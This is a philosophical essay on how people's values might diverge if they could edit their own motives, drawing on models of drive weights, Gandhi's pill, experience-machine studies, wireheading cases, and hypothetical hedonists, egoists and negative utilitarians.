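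With k = 2, Ann's squared weights are 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.345. Dividing each by that sum gives new weights of about 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. This edit is fairly modest, and her friends might not notice it. After three more rounds, pleasure has 89% of the total weight.

| Editing rule | Ann after four rounds (pleasure / survival / compassion) | Ben after four rounds (pleasure / survival / compassion) |
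|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 89.4% / 10.6% / 0.05% | 10.6% / 89.4% / 0.05% |
| k = 1 | 40% / 35% / 25% | 35% / 40% / 25% |
| k = 0.5 | 33.8% / 33.5% / 32.8% | 33.5% / 33.8% / 32.8% |

This happens because each round multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between any two weights by k. Every imbalance therefore grows if k is more than one and shrinks if k is less than one, in which case all the weights approach one third. Over four rounds, the gap between Ann's and Ben's weights for pleasure grows from 5 percentage points to 79 with k = 2, and shrinks to about a quarter of a point with k = 0.5.

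A person with a high k likes her strongest motives and weakens whatever gets in their way, as Steve did when he took pills against aggression. A person with a low k worries about being one-sided and builds up the concerns she has neglected. Both attitudes are common, and Ann's three weights don't determine which she will have. Ann and Ben could begin with identical weights and still diverge if she edited with k = 2 and he with k = 0.5. So to stay close, two people need similar attitudes to their own values as well as similar values.

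Compassion nearly vanishes in both of them when k = 2. They share this change, so it isn't divergence, but it would matter a good deal to everyone else.

The model assumes that Ann never learns anything, never talks to Ben, and always applies the same rule, although an edit might change her rule along with her weights. Because the weights must add up to one, she also can't strengthen one drive without weakening the others in relative terms.

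This last feature clarifies what k = 1 represents. Suppose Ann refuses any edit that reduces the share of any of her drives. Every change in the weights reduces at least one drive's share, so she refuses them all and stays at k = 1. An agent like Omohundro's chess and checkers player also stays at k = 1, but because it judges every proposed set of weights by the weights it already has.

Few people are that rigid. On a gentler view, reflection is a negotiation among a person's current values. A woman with ordinary moral rules against stealing, lying and killing might want to know which charity to support. Her rules don't help her choose, so she considers utilitarianism, which does. But utilitarianism also requires her to break a promise to her sister whenever that would do slightly more good. She might then apply it only to decisions about charity, amend it to respect promises, or give it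 up. Ainslie describes similar bargaining, but between a person's present and future selves. On this view, people adopt a new value only in a form compatible with the values they already have, so someone who edited herself this way would probably change slowly.

A negotiation offers less protection than a veto, however, because compromises tend to favour the stronger side. If the woman's motive for keeping promises is weak, the amended principle may protect it only in cases that never arise. A long series of such compromises could look much like k = 2. The motives can also change while she deliberates. Byrnes describes someone who is trying to work out the moral thing to do, notices that some of their preferences are inconsistent, and keeps thinking until one gives way. During this thinking, their brain is updating their desires as well as their beliefs.

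### One per cent at a time

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander uses a weaker version of Gandhi's pill to show how someone who would refuse a large change can arrive at it through small ones. Gandhi can earn a million dollars by taking a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. This looks like a good deal, because a man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance isn't going to kill anybody, and the money could save lives.

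Gandhi decides that he can safely go down to 95%, so he takes five pills. But the man who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of Gandhi's pacifism. He doesn't want to become a murderer either, but he minds the prospect a little less, and 90% seems fine to him. If every version of Gandhi accepts another five-point drop, he will end up taking a hundred pills, and will have a hundred million dollars and no reluctance to kill.

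Each version of Gandhi chooses correctly about the pill in front of him, so the error, if there is one, is the first Gandhi's failure to predict what his successors will do. Alexander suggests that he choose a stopping point in advance and bind himself to it. For example, he could give his most treasured possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The 95% Gandhi would like to move the limit to 90% and hold it there, but by then it's too late to change it.

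Steve's case, in which a man who hated violence came to favour extinction, works in much the same way, though nobody was paying him. Alexander thinks real slippery slopes arise when changing the rules also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change. Editing one's own motives, almost by definition, changes one's opinions about what to edit next.

Drift needn't produce divergence, since people offered the same bribe might all drift in the same direction. But where they stopped would be partly arbitrary. Two people with equal self-control, who both foresaw the danger and set limits, could end up some distance apart because one chose five pills as a round number and stopped at 95%, while the other chose twenty and stopped at 80%.

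### Choosing for the person you will become

Gandhi knows what the murder pill does, but the philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), considers choices in which people can't know what they would be choosing. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say it's wonderful and that a human can't understand what it's like. You can't imagine the life well enough to judge how much you would enjoy it, and accepting would change what you want. Paul thinks having a first child is the same kind of choice.

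Bostrom also gives parenthood as a case of people willingly changing their final goals, not just their beliefs about them. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. She may already have the final goal of becoming someone who loves another person in that way, or she may want the life of a parent and accept the new love as part of it. Either explanation makes her choice consistent with goal protection. But goal protection then rules out much less than it seemed to in Gandhi's case, because almost any edit could serve some existing wish to become a different kind of person.

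Someone deciding whether to edit their motives could judge the choice by their present values or by the ones they'd have afterward. They can't always defer to the later values. In an example from Arbital, a pill would make you think it right to murder twelve-year-olds in secret, but you shouldn't conclude that murdering them will be right once you've taken it. Still, it doesn't always seem right to consider only present values. If a shy man knew he'd be delighted to have become sociable, it would be odd for him to give that no weight.

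Paul's own proposal is that people can choose such experiences for the sake of discovery, because they want to find out who they will become. That seems more suitable for parenthood than for moral values, where the discovery might be at other people's expense. Self-modification does offer an option that parenthood doesn't, which is to try the change for a week and have it reverse automatically. Ruth would then remember life without jealousy and judge it with her original motives. (The reversal has to be automatic. If she could cancel it on the last day, the edited Ruth would make the decision.)

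In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), the economists B. Douglas Bernheim, Luca Braghieri and colleagues build a formal theory of the choice between present and future values. They assume that people adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. When a person thinks about the future, she gives some weight to her current worldview and some to the one she expects to have. The economists call the trait that sets these weights mindset flexibility.

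In a simplified example with invented numbers, Owen is ambitious and is wondering whether to become contented instead. If he stays ambitious, he'll work long hours and win a promotion, and by ambitious standards that life is worth 6 out of 10. If he becomes contented, he'll take a quiet job, which is worth 3 by ambitious standards and 9 by contented ones. If f is the weight he gives to the standards he would have afterwards, becoming contented is worth 3(1 − f) + 9f = 3 + 6f. This is more than 6 only if f is greater than one half, so Owen changes only if he is flexible enough to give the standards he would have afterwards more weight than his current ones.

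Now suppose Owen has become contented and rates his quiet life at 9. Returning to ambition would mean a life worth 6 by ambitious standards and perhaps 2 by contented ones, so he stays contented however flexible he is. His new worldview is harder to change than his ambitious one was, because it suits the life he leads. If his firm had collapsed while he was still ambitious, so that years of long hours would lead to a life worth only 2 by ambitious standards, the quiet job would have looked better to him even with no flexibility at all.

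In this example, two people with the same flexibility could adopt different worldviews only because one person's firm went bankrupt. Very high flexibility could instead make people's worldviews converge, but in an unattractive way. Someone who judged every worldview entirely by its own standards would pick whichever was easiest to satisfy, and a population of such people might all end up happily staring at a wall.

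### What people say they would change

The arguments so far are about what people have reason to do, but there is also some evidence about what they would be willing to do. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), by Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin, describes four studies that asked young, healthy people about drugs that would improve social, emotional and cognitive abilities. The participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. Whether they thought an enhancement was morally acceptable strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

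Moral traits seem to be among the most fundamental of all. The paper *Moral Enhancement Can Kill* describes five studies by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014), who asked people which mental changes would most alter someone's identity. They varied the story:

- A patient loses one mental faculty after a brain transplant.
- Someone takes a pill that alters a mental feature.
- A soul moves into a new body, and some traits go with it.
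- A person is reincarnated, and some traits persist.
- You meet an old friend who has changed over the years.

In all five studies, participants treated moral traits as the most important to identity, ahead even of memory. On this view, a friend who had lost his memories would be more recognisably himself than one who had lost his honesty or compassion.

Together, the two sets of studies suggest that people would be happy to improve their memories but wary of changing their morals. If people behaved this way with real editing technology, most of them might keep k close to one, and the argument for divergence would be much weaker.

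This evidence is limited for several reasons. Strohminger and Nichols asked about identity, not willingness to change, and people sometimes want to become a different person. More importantly, Riis and colleagues found that the reluctance was easy to remove. When an advertisement presented a drug as enabling people to be themselves rather than as enhancing them, interest in altering a fundamental trait rose, and the preference for altering less fundamental ones disappeared. People could describe nearly any edit that way. Ruth can say that her real self isn't jealous, and the mafioso can say that his isn't soft. Divergence also doesn't require everyone to edit, since even if nine people in ten leave their morals alone, the tenth can move a long way from the others.

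*Moral Enhancement Can Kill* goes further and concludes that changing someone's moral traits can end her life. Suppose moral traits are essential to identity, and a drug replaces all hundred of someone's moral traits at once. Then the person who took the drug no longer exists, and someone else has her body and memories. If the drug replaces the traits one at a time, it's much harder to say when she died, since no single replacement seems enough to end a life. Gandhi's pills raise the same puzzle, because an unwillingness to become somebody else would protect him from the large pill but do little to protect him from the small ones.

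The paper suggests that people who volunteer for moral enhancement may survive it. They presumably volunteer because they want to be better people, and this wish, which is itself a moral trait, could last through the process. That is plausible, but the wish wouldn't help keep people's values from diverging. Steve wanted to be a better person from his first pill to his last, but his idea of what was better changed.

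### Would a psychopath take the pill?

In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, Gandhi refuses to become a murderer. Yudkowsky has also considered whether a murderer would agree to become more like Gandhi. The philosopher Richard Chappell had objected to his account of morality, arguing that if Bob and Sally each use "wrong" to refer to their own standards, they aren't really disagreeing about abortion. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that people can be mistaken about what their own standards imply, and that most humans would probably respond to the same facts and arguments. Bob and Sally can therefore have a real disagreement, in which at least one of them is wrong.

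Psychopaths, who feel little concern for others, are the obvious difficulty. Yudkowsky proposes that a psychopath still shares a moral frame of reference with the rest of us if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him a non-psychopath. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill himself if he learned that brain damage had impaired his ability to care about people. He concedes that some psychopaths might refuse, but he thinks it extreme to say of another human being that "we have nothing to argue about", and would reserve that claim for a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

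The test is hard to reconcile with the Gandhi example. If agents protect their goals, a psychopath who cares only about himself should refuse a pill that would make him spend money on strangers, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses his. Yudkowsky would take the pill, but he is describing someone who already wants to care about others. The test makes sense only if most psychopaths have some concern that their condition obstructs, or some wish to be different. A psychopath might also take the pill for selfish reasons, perhaps loneliness or weariness of prison. He would then pass the test without having shared anyone's moral outlook beforehand.

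Readers of the essay asked about the reverse case, in which ordinary people choose to become psychopaths. One guessed that many would take that pill if it had few social consequences. Another, whose highest goal was to be happy, found the question harder. This reader might be perfectly happy as a psychopath, but would have to be someone else, and "I don't know that I care about whether he is." This illustrates what Strohminger and Nichols found, since even a professed egoist treated concern for other people as part of who he was. A further objection was that psychopathy isn't a sharply separate condition, and that people differ by degrees in how they respond to moral considerations.

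Byrnes develops this last point. He calls Yudkowsky's essay too optimistic, and guesses that people who reflected on their values would end up with importantly different ones, "not just in unusual cases like sociopaths", but across the population. His reason is that people have the same drives in different strengths, which matters whenever the drives conflict. If a thief has robbed a neighbour and is now sorry, compassion inclines people to let him go and the desire for revenge inclines them to punish him, so two people with different balances of these drives can hear the same arguments and still reach different verdicts.

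Byrnes is guessing here and doesn't measure how much the drives vary. But the pill test wouldn't detect the variation he has in mind, because it only tests whether people would choose to care about others, which almost everyone might, and not how much they would choose to care. Ruth and Owen would both take the cure for psychopathy. If the pill also let them set how much they cared, they might choose different levels and then disagree about whether to forgive the thief.

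## Where would a hedonist, an egoist and a negative utilitarian end up?

Ann and Ben began with nearly the same drives. After four rounds of strengthening whatever was already strongest, Ann cared about little except pleasure and Ben about little except his own survival. A third person, Mina, has the same three drives, but her compassion is slightly stronger than the other two. The same edits leave her caring about little except other people's pain. Ann is now close to being a hedonist, Ben an egoist and Mina a negative utilitarian. Many people who find one of these views attractive in a seminar live quite differently because they have other motives, but Ann, Ben and Mina have mostly got rid of their other motives.

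### Ann gets a button

As a hedonist, Ann would remove envy and regret, which most people would be glad to lose. She would also remove some motives that people tend to be proud of, such as the wish to know the truth when it is depressing. Eventually she might wonder why she should have to do anything to feel good when an electrode could produce the feeling directly.

A few patients have been in roughly this position. In the 1960s the psychiatrist Robert Heath and his colleagues implanted electrodes in a young man known as B-19 and gave him a button to switch on the current. He pressed it up to thousands of times and protested when they took it away. The 1986 report that Fabiano cites describes a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to relieve chronic pain. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, she spent whole days stimulating herself, lost interest in her husband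 and children, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

In *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008), the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach doubt that these patients had found a pleasure so great that nothing else could compete. Heath reported that the current gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, but never quoted him as saying so. The current aroused him without bringing him to orgasm, and it made him want more sex as well as more current. The woman described erotic sensations mixed with "an undercurrent of anxiety", and she was extremely thirsty.

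Berridge and Kringelbach distinguish liking something, which means getting pleasure from it, from wanting it. Researchers measure liking in rats by watching their faces, because rats, like human babies, stick out their tongues at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Some electrodes make rats eat much more without increasing their signs of liking the food. By contrast, drugs that activate opioid receptors in certain spots of a rat's brain, each about a cubic millimetre, can double or triple its liking reactions to sugar. People show a similar split. According to the review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a medicine that raises dopamine levels doesn't make ordinary people report more pleasure, but the dopamine surges after a dose of amphetamine track how much people want more of it.

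So Ann could put her electrode in the wrong place and become unable to stop pressing a button she doesn't enjoy. By her own standards that would be a disaster, and the compulsion would keep her from fixing it. A careful hedonist would have to judge each edit by how it felt and ignore how badly she wanted to continue, which may be hard to do while she feels that urge.

Some stimulation does seem to be pleasant. Nautilus describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system. A neurologist tried different voltages and asked him to rate his feelings out of 10. At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts his happiness was 10, his anxiety had gone, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts it was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety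 rose to 7. They settled on 3 volts. The next day he asked for a higher setting, to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. The neurologist refused, and the man eventually stopped coming to his check-ups.

Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses another patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who felt very happy with the stimulation although it did nothing for the symptoms. The psychiatrist ended it. In both cases a doctor set the limit, but Ann has no doctor to do that. The German patient's request for only a little more is somewhat reassuring, but he made it after one day at 3 volts, and nobody knows what he would have done if he could have set the voltage himself.

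### Why not stay at the maximum?

If Ann felt the greatest possible pleasure at every moment, she would feel no worse when her house caught fire, and so might not leave it. The philosopher David Pearce's proposal avoids this problem. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto he put online in 1995, he argues that we should use biotechnology to replace suffering with gradients of well-being. People would still feel better at some times than at others, but even their worst moments would be good.

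Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ann's moods now range from −10 to +10, and an edit shifts the range to between +10 and +30. Burning her hand might take her from 25 down to 12. She would feel better at 12 than she does today on her best day, but 12 is still worse than 25, so she would pull her hand away. She could still prefer some friends and books to others and learn from her mistakes. Pearce points out that some people are already exceptionally cheerful by temperament and get plenty done. That's reasonable evidence that people could function after a modest shift, but weaker evidence that they could function in a range no human has ever experienced.

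In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, Pearce lists three routes to greater happiness: electrodes, drugs, and genetic changes to the "hedonic set point", the mood people tend to return to after good and bad events. He thinks a drug like ecstasy is a poor long-term answer because its effects are brief and the brain compensates for them. He expects that parents will soon be able to choose an approximate set point for their children. A child who grew up with a high one would never have made Ann's choice, and would judge every later edit from a starting point their parents had picked.

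Gradients suit someone who values other things besides pleasure, but it's less clear that they would satisfy Ann for long. Whenever she is at 12, she is missing 18 points of pleasure, and she puts up with the loss only because her ups and downs keep her alive. Once machines can feed her and put out the fire, she has no reason to keep those ups and downs. A hedonist would probably stop at Pearce's gradients if her power were limited and go past them if it were unlimited. Pearce seems to recognise this. In posts collected in HedWeb's *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), he very tentatively predicts a future of gradients but also finds it plausible that something more like a cosmic orgasm will eventually spread through the universe.

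### Would anyone else plug in?

Most people aren't like Ann, as the philosopher Robert Nozick tried to show with a thought experiment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that he imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. In his 1989 version, you plug in for life and forget that you did. Everybody else can plug in too, so you needn't stay behind to look after them. Nozick thought most people would refuse, and took this to show that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. If he was right, most people have a motive that would stop them from modifying themselves just to feel bliss.

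Most people refuse to plug into the experience machine when asked in Nozick's way. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) found that 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that his thought experiment rules out, for example that the machine might break down.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when he told them nothing about their real lives, 13% when real life meant a maximum-security prison, and 50% when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people mostly want to keep the life they are used to, whether or not it's real. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) repeats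 the argument and adds that people already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13% figure, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was. People would want to avoid prison even without a bias toward the familiar. The Monaco result is more surprising, although De Brigard had only about two dozen students in each group.

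Weijers tried to reduce the effect of familiarity by asking students to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, and 55% chose the machine. Basil Smith instead attributed such results to people's reasonable desire to keep particular things they value, especially their relationships. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers tested this on American adults recruited online. He asked them to ignore the effects on others and say what would be best for themselves, and 42% of 140 people said they should plug in. When he told a second group that all their family and friends had already plugged into machines of their own, 68% of 101 people said they should.

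If these answers are any guide to behaviour, much of what keeps people out of the machine is attachment to other people outside it. Each person who plugs in therefore gives her friends less reason to stay out. Two circles of friends could start with the same values, and one might all go in within a year while the other, because nobody plugged in early, stayed outside for good.

Still, 32% of Weijers's second group would have stayed in reality after losing everybody they loved. Another test suggests that many people prefer reality when it is just as pleasant as the alternative. Rowland asked people to compare two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, one real and one in a machine, and over 90% chose the real one. But he didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. And people who choose reality when the pleasure is equal might still give it up for much more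 pleasure.

### Whose pleasure?

So far Ann has wanted pleasure for herself. Her sister, call her Joan, agrees that only pleasure is good but wants as much of it as possible to exist, no matter who feels it. (Henry Sidgwick thought reason alone couldn't decide between these two aims.)

Joan would turn down the experience machine, at least for now. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by staying outside she might persuade two other people to plug in, and two blissful lives are better than one. So the sisters would make nearly opposite edits. Ann would delete her ambition because it makes her restless, while Joan would delete her laziness, her special love for Ann, and perhaps her need for weekends. Joan might live quite miserably for decades and think it worthwhile.

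Joan also needs to understand other people's suffering, which could be difficult if she were always happy. Pearce gives the example of a woman who finds everything funny, even her own child drowning, when doctors stimulate her brain. Ann might not mind being like that, but Joan couldn't do her work in that state.

If Ann and Joan became powerful enough, Ann would want a secure machine and a reliable electricity supply. Joan would want to convert whatever matter she could reach into hedonium, a hypothetical material arranged to produce the most pleasure possible. That would include the matter in Ann's machine, if it could produce more pleasure in another form.

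Even two people like Joan could disagree about what to build. The online essay *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* asks how anyone could tell whether a very alien mind was happy. A switch whose positions are labelled "pleasure" and "pain" presumably feels nothing. The essay proposes valuing experiences only to the extent that they resemble human ones, but a commenter thinks there could be kinds of experience better than any we know. One Joan might therefore fill the galaxy with happy simulated people, while another might want most of that space for minds with better kinds of experience.

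People who only want to be kinder face a milder danger. Fabiano (2020), in *The fragility of moral traits to technological interventions*, suggests that someone who greatly strengthened her wish to please others might start inducing pleasure in them artificially and neglect truthfulness and variety. She could end up acting like a hedonist without believing in hedonism.

### Should Ben delete his guilt?

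Ben, the egoist, thinks pleasure, money, independence and a long life are all good for him. His guilt and empathy cost him money, so he considers deleting them.

David Hume discussed someone like Ben in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume's "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is usually the best policy and generally follows it, but cheats whenever he can get away with it. Hume admitted that such a man would be hard to convince by argument. He replied that honest people have peace of mind worth more than anything the knave can steal, and that knaves who plan to cheat only in moderation tend to give in to some great temptation and get caught.

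Self-modification weakens both of Hume's replies. If Ben deletes his guilt, he can cheat and keep his peace of mind. If he also strengthens his self-control, he can resist the temptations that other knaves give in to. He can't so easily change how other people respond to him.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a purely self-interested person would do better to become someone who doesn't cheat. Gauthier calls a person who cheats whenever it pays a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them, and avoids the others. Suppose that when two people meet, each gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they go their separate ways. If one cheats the other, the cheat gets 3 and the victim gets 0. Let

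- r be the share of the population who are constrained maximisers,
- p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other, and
- q be the chance that a cheat fools a constrained maximiser.

On average, a constrained maximiser then gets 1 + rp − (1 − r)q from a meeting, and a straightforward maximiser gets 1 + 2rq. The constrained maximiser does better if p/q is greater than (1 + r)/r.

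If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than cheats only when p is more than three times q. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.15, constrained maximisers average 1.225 and cheats 1.15, so Ben should keep his scruples. If q doubles to 0.3, constrained maximisers average 1.15 and cheats 1.30, so he should delete them.

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt and sympathy help the people who have them, because they are hard to fake and so let others recognise their character. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating you probably won't do it, and you can often see in her face that she would feel that way. Frank and his colleagues tested this by having strangers talk for half an hour and then play a game in which each could cheat the others. The players predicted better than chance, though far from perfectly, who would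 cheat. On this account, Ben's business partners may stop working with him if he deletes his empathy.

Frank was writing about people who can't redesign their faces. With self-modification, a great deal depends on whether people first become able to fake emotional signals or to inspect one another's motives directly. If people like Ben could delete their guilt and still blush, sincere-looking emotions would soon stop being good evidence of motives, and Gauthier's q would rise. If people could inspect motives directly, q would fall to zero, and a constrained maximiser would do better than a cheat as long as there was anyone else to cooperate with.

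Derek Parfit extended the argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined being an egoist who can't lie convincingly and whose car breaks down in a desert at night. A stranger could drive him home, and he offers her a large reward when they get there. But he knows that paying will do him no good once he is home, so he can't sincerely promise to pay, and the stranger drives off without him. He would have been better off if he had been disposed to keep promises even when keeping them was worse for him.

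Parfit concluded that egoism can imply that a person should stop being an egoist. He didn't think this refuted egoism, since a theory can be true even if it's bad for you to believe it. Gauthier thought that if it's rational to acquire a disposition, it's also rational to act on it, whereas Parfit thought it could be rational to make yourself act irrationally. On either view, Ben should make himself someone who keeps promises.

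He would prefer a temporary change, so that his honesty switched off once he no longer needed anyone. But if the stranger in the desert can read his motives, she can also see that the change is temporary, and she'll insist on one he can't undo.

At that point, the advantages of being trustworthy will mostly disappear. If cooperating brings Ben 1.1 instead of 2, while cheating still brings 3, p must be more than thirty times q for constraint to benefit him, again with half the population constrained. The model also leaves out force, and a sufficiently powerful egoist could take what he wanted without deceiving anybody. Gauthier accepted that his kind of morality doesn't protect animals, or people who have nothing to offer in return.

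So Ben's destination depends on the order of events. If he has to make himself permanently honest while he still needs other people, he may remain honest after he becomes invulnerable, and be glad of it. If he becomes invulnerable first, he will probably delete his guilt and never miss it. (He does have one selfish reason to hesitate. If moral traits are as essential to identity as Strohminger and Nichols's participants thought, the man who enjoys the proceeds may not be Ben.)

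### Mina and the painless weapon

Negative utilitarianism comes in stronger and weaker versions. On the strong version, reducing suffering is the only moral aim. On the weak version, happiness counts too, but suffering counts for more. Suppose a life has 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. On the weak version, it is worth 100 − 30 = 70 if suffering counts three times as much as happiness, and 100 − 200 = −100 if suffering counts twenty times as much. On the strong version, it is worth −10 however much happiness it contains. On some views in between, happiness can outweigh a headache but not torture.

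Mina holds the strong version of negative utilitarianism. Her own suffering counts as much as anyone else's, so she has some reason to remove it. But she could prevent far more suffering in other people than she will ever feel, and her distress at their pain motivates her to do so. She should keep the distress if she can't remove it without losing that motivation.

The difference between wanting and liking suggests that an edit might let Mina want to relieve suffering without being upset by it. In 2008 the psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer and his colleagues reported on depressed patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. When the doctors switched on the current, one man noticed no change in how he felt, but said he had never seen Cologne's cathedral and meant to go. He went the day after his operation. But serenity could distort Mina's view of pain. Pearce argues that a masochist watching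 real cruelty misunderstands the victim's pain, because the brain's own opioids make it seem enjoyable. If Mina were permanently serene, she might likewise forget how bad pain is and turn to easier work.

The negative utilitarian would also closely examine her love of life and her fear of death, since both incline her to think that existence is worth its pains. Without them, she would have little reason left to reject the conclusion that it isn't, which most people find appalling.

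In a 1958 paper, the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. He argued that a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it, because some people would certainly suffer if humanity survived, and using the weapon would prevent that. Smart was replying to Karl Popper, who had proposed in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that we should aim to minimise suffering instead of maximising happiness. Popper was thinking about public policy and presumably didn't intend this conclusion.

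In practice, no such weapon exists, and real attempts to destroy humanity would probably fail and leave the survivors in misery. Almost everyone wants to live, so a group that openly planned extinction would make enemies of people who might otherwise have helped it to reduce suffering. Mina might also want people to survive because only they could ever help wild animals. These are good reasons for her not to pursue such a weapon now, but like Ben's reasons for honesty, they weaken as her power grows. To reassure other people, she might have to bind herself before she became powerful, as Ben did.

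Moral uncertainty gives Mina a different reason for restraint. If she is 95% sure of her view, there is a 5% chance that she would permanently destroy something enormously valuable. How to weigh that chance is controversial, because it's unclear how to compare a unit of value on one moral theory with a unit on another. This reason also protects humanity only while Mina remains unsure. She might well come to see her doubts as a bias left over from her love of life and edit them out too.

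She could instead adopt the weak version. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, then painless destruction is right only if the future would contain more than a third as much suffering as happiness. That's a much more sensible view, but it doesn't rule out destruction, because the answer depends on a forecast and on how much weight she gives suffering. A negative utilitarian who counted suffering twenty times as much as happiness could decide to use the weapon based on the same forecast.

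Strong negative utilitarians have trouble even with very good futures. Suppose everyone will live in perfect happiness for a billion years, except that one person will prick her finger tomorrow. Their view favors painlessly ending all life tonight, because that would prevent the pinprick. They can reply that most of what we value, such as friendship and justice, is valuable because it prevents suffering. That explains why they would protect friendship in the world as it is, but it doesn't help in the pinprick case, where there is almost no suffering left to prevent.

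### Bliss everywhere, or nothing at all

Joan wants as much pleasure as possible to exist, which makes her a classical utilitarian or close to one. She and Mina agree that suffering is bad, that everyone's suffering counts equally, and that only consequences matter, so they could work for the same charity for forty years without seriously disagreeing.

Then someone offers to fill a distant galaxy with hedonium. The project will produce a trillion units of happiness and one unit of suffering, when a worker stubs his toe. Joan values the project at almost a trillion, while Mina values it at −1. Mina would be indifferent if nobody got hurt, but no real project on that scale could be free of risk, so in practice she would nearly always prefer the galaxy to stay empty.

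Joan can't easily use Smart's objection against Mina, either. The philosopher Simon Knutsson has pointed out that classical utilitarianism has a similar implication. If Joan could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with happier beings, by her theory she should. To the people killed, it would hardly matter whether they were replaced by hedonium or by nothing.

Pearce, a negative utilitarian himself, thinks there might be a compromise. Negative utilitarians will accept very different futures so long as nobody's experience falls below zero. Most people who care about satisfying preferences wouldn't mind being much happier, if the change were safe and cautious. Joan could then fill the space around the inhabited region with hedonium, which her theory seems to demand and which most of the others wouldn't care about either way. Pearce acknowledges that it is absurd to propose a policy for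 the whole galaxy in a blog post. A commenter on the essay about wireheaders also suggests dividing up the universe, with part of it for humans and part for whatever impartial reasoning recommends. Joan might accept, since most of a universe could still hold a lot of hedonium, but Mina would want to know what the others were going to do with their share.

| | Ann or Joan (hedonists) | Ben (egoist) | Mina (negative utilitarian) |
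|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | In favour, because pain is bad | In favour, because he may need an operation | In favour, because it prevents suffering |
| Cures for disease | In favour, because illness spoils enjoyment | In favour, because he may fall ill | In favour, because most diseases hurt |
| Safety from disasters | In favour, because the dead enjoy nothing | In favour, because he could be killed | In favour, because disasters are rarely painless |
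| Control over their own motives | Ann removes whatever makes her unhappy; Joan removes whatever stops her working | Deletes his guilt, unless others can tell | Keeps her concern, and loses the distress if she can |
| Machines that meet every need | Ann swaps her gradients for constant bliss; Joan keeps working | Stops cooperating, unless he has already made himself honest | Turns to the suffering that remains, including that of animals |
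| Power to remake the world | Ann guards her machine; Joan fills the universe with pleasure | Makes himself safe from everyone else | Redesigns minds so that nothing suffers, or ends life |

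## Why might small differences in values become large ones?

Ann, Ben and Mina all approve of anaesthesia, but with enough power they would build three incompatible worlds. That may seem to be because each had edited away nearly everything except one drive. Ruth and Owen have done nothing so drastic, and they give the same answer to nearly every moral question anyone asks them.

People whose values differ only slightly could still end up wanting very different things. Their values might keep moving apart as they think and edit themselves. Or their values might stay the same while their power grows, until a difference that never mattered before determines what they choose. In that second case, the outcomes they want diverge but their values don't, though the distinction may not matter to anyone who has to share a world with them.

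### Finland and Costa Rica

The best tennis players serve fast, but the fastest servers are very good players rather than the best. Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2015) explains why this happens with almost any two things that are imperfectly correlated. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are unrelated to each other, and on nothing else. Perhaps ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence (about one person in 30,000). With so few, probably none is exceptionally conscientious too. But about 500 people are three standard deviations above average, and several of those will also be two above average in conscientiousness. They score 3 + 2 = 5, while a typical member of the most intelligent group scores 4 + 0 = 4. So the richest person is probably very intelligent, but not the most intelligent.

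Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* extends this idea to concepts. Scandinavian countries are the happiest if you ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries if you ask how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries if you ask how meaningful their lives are. Alexander thinks nobody learns which of these three things "happy" refers to. A child hears her parents call a millionaire with a loving family happy and a prisoner in chronic pain sad, and every definition fits both examples. Two people who settle on different definitions will agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They could agree on 99.9% of such questions and never notice the difference, unless someone asked them to compare Costa Rica with Finland.

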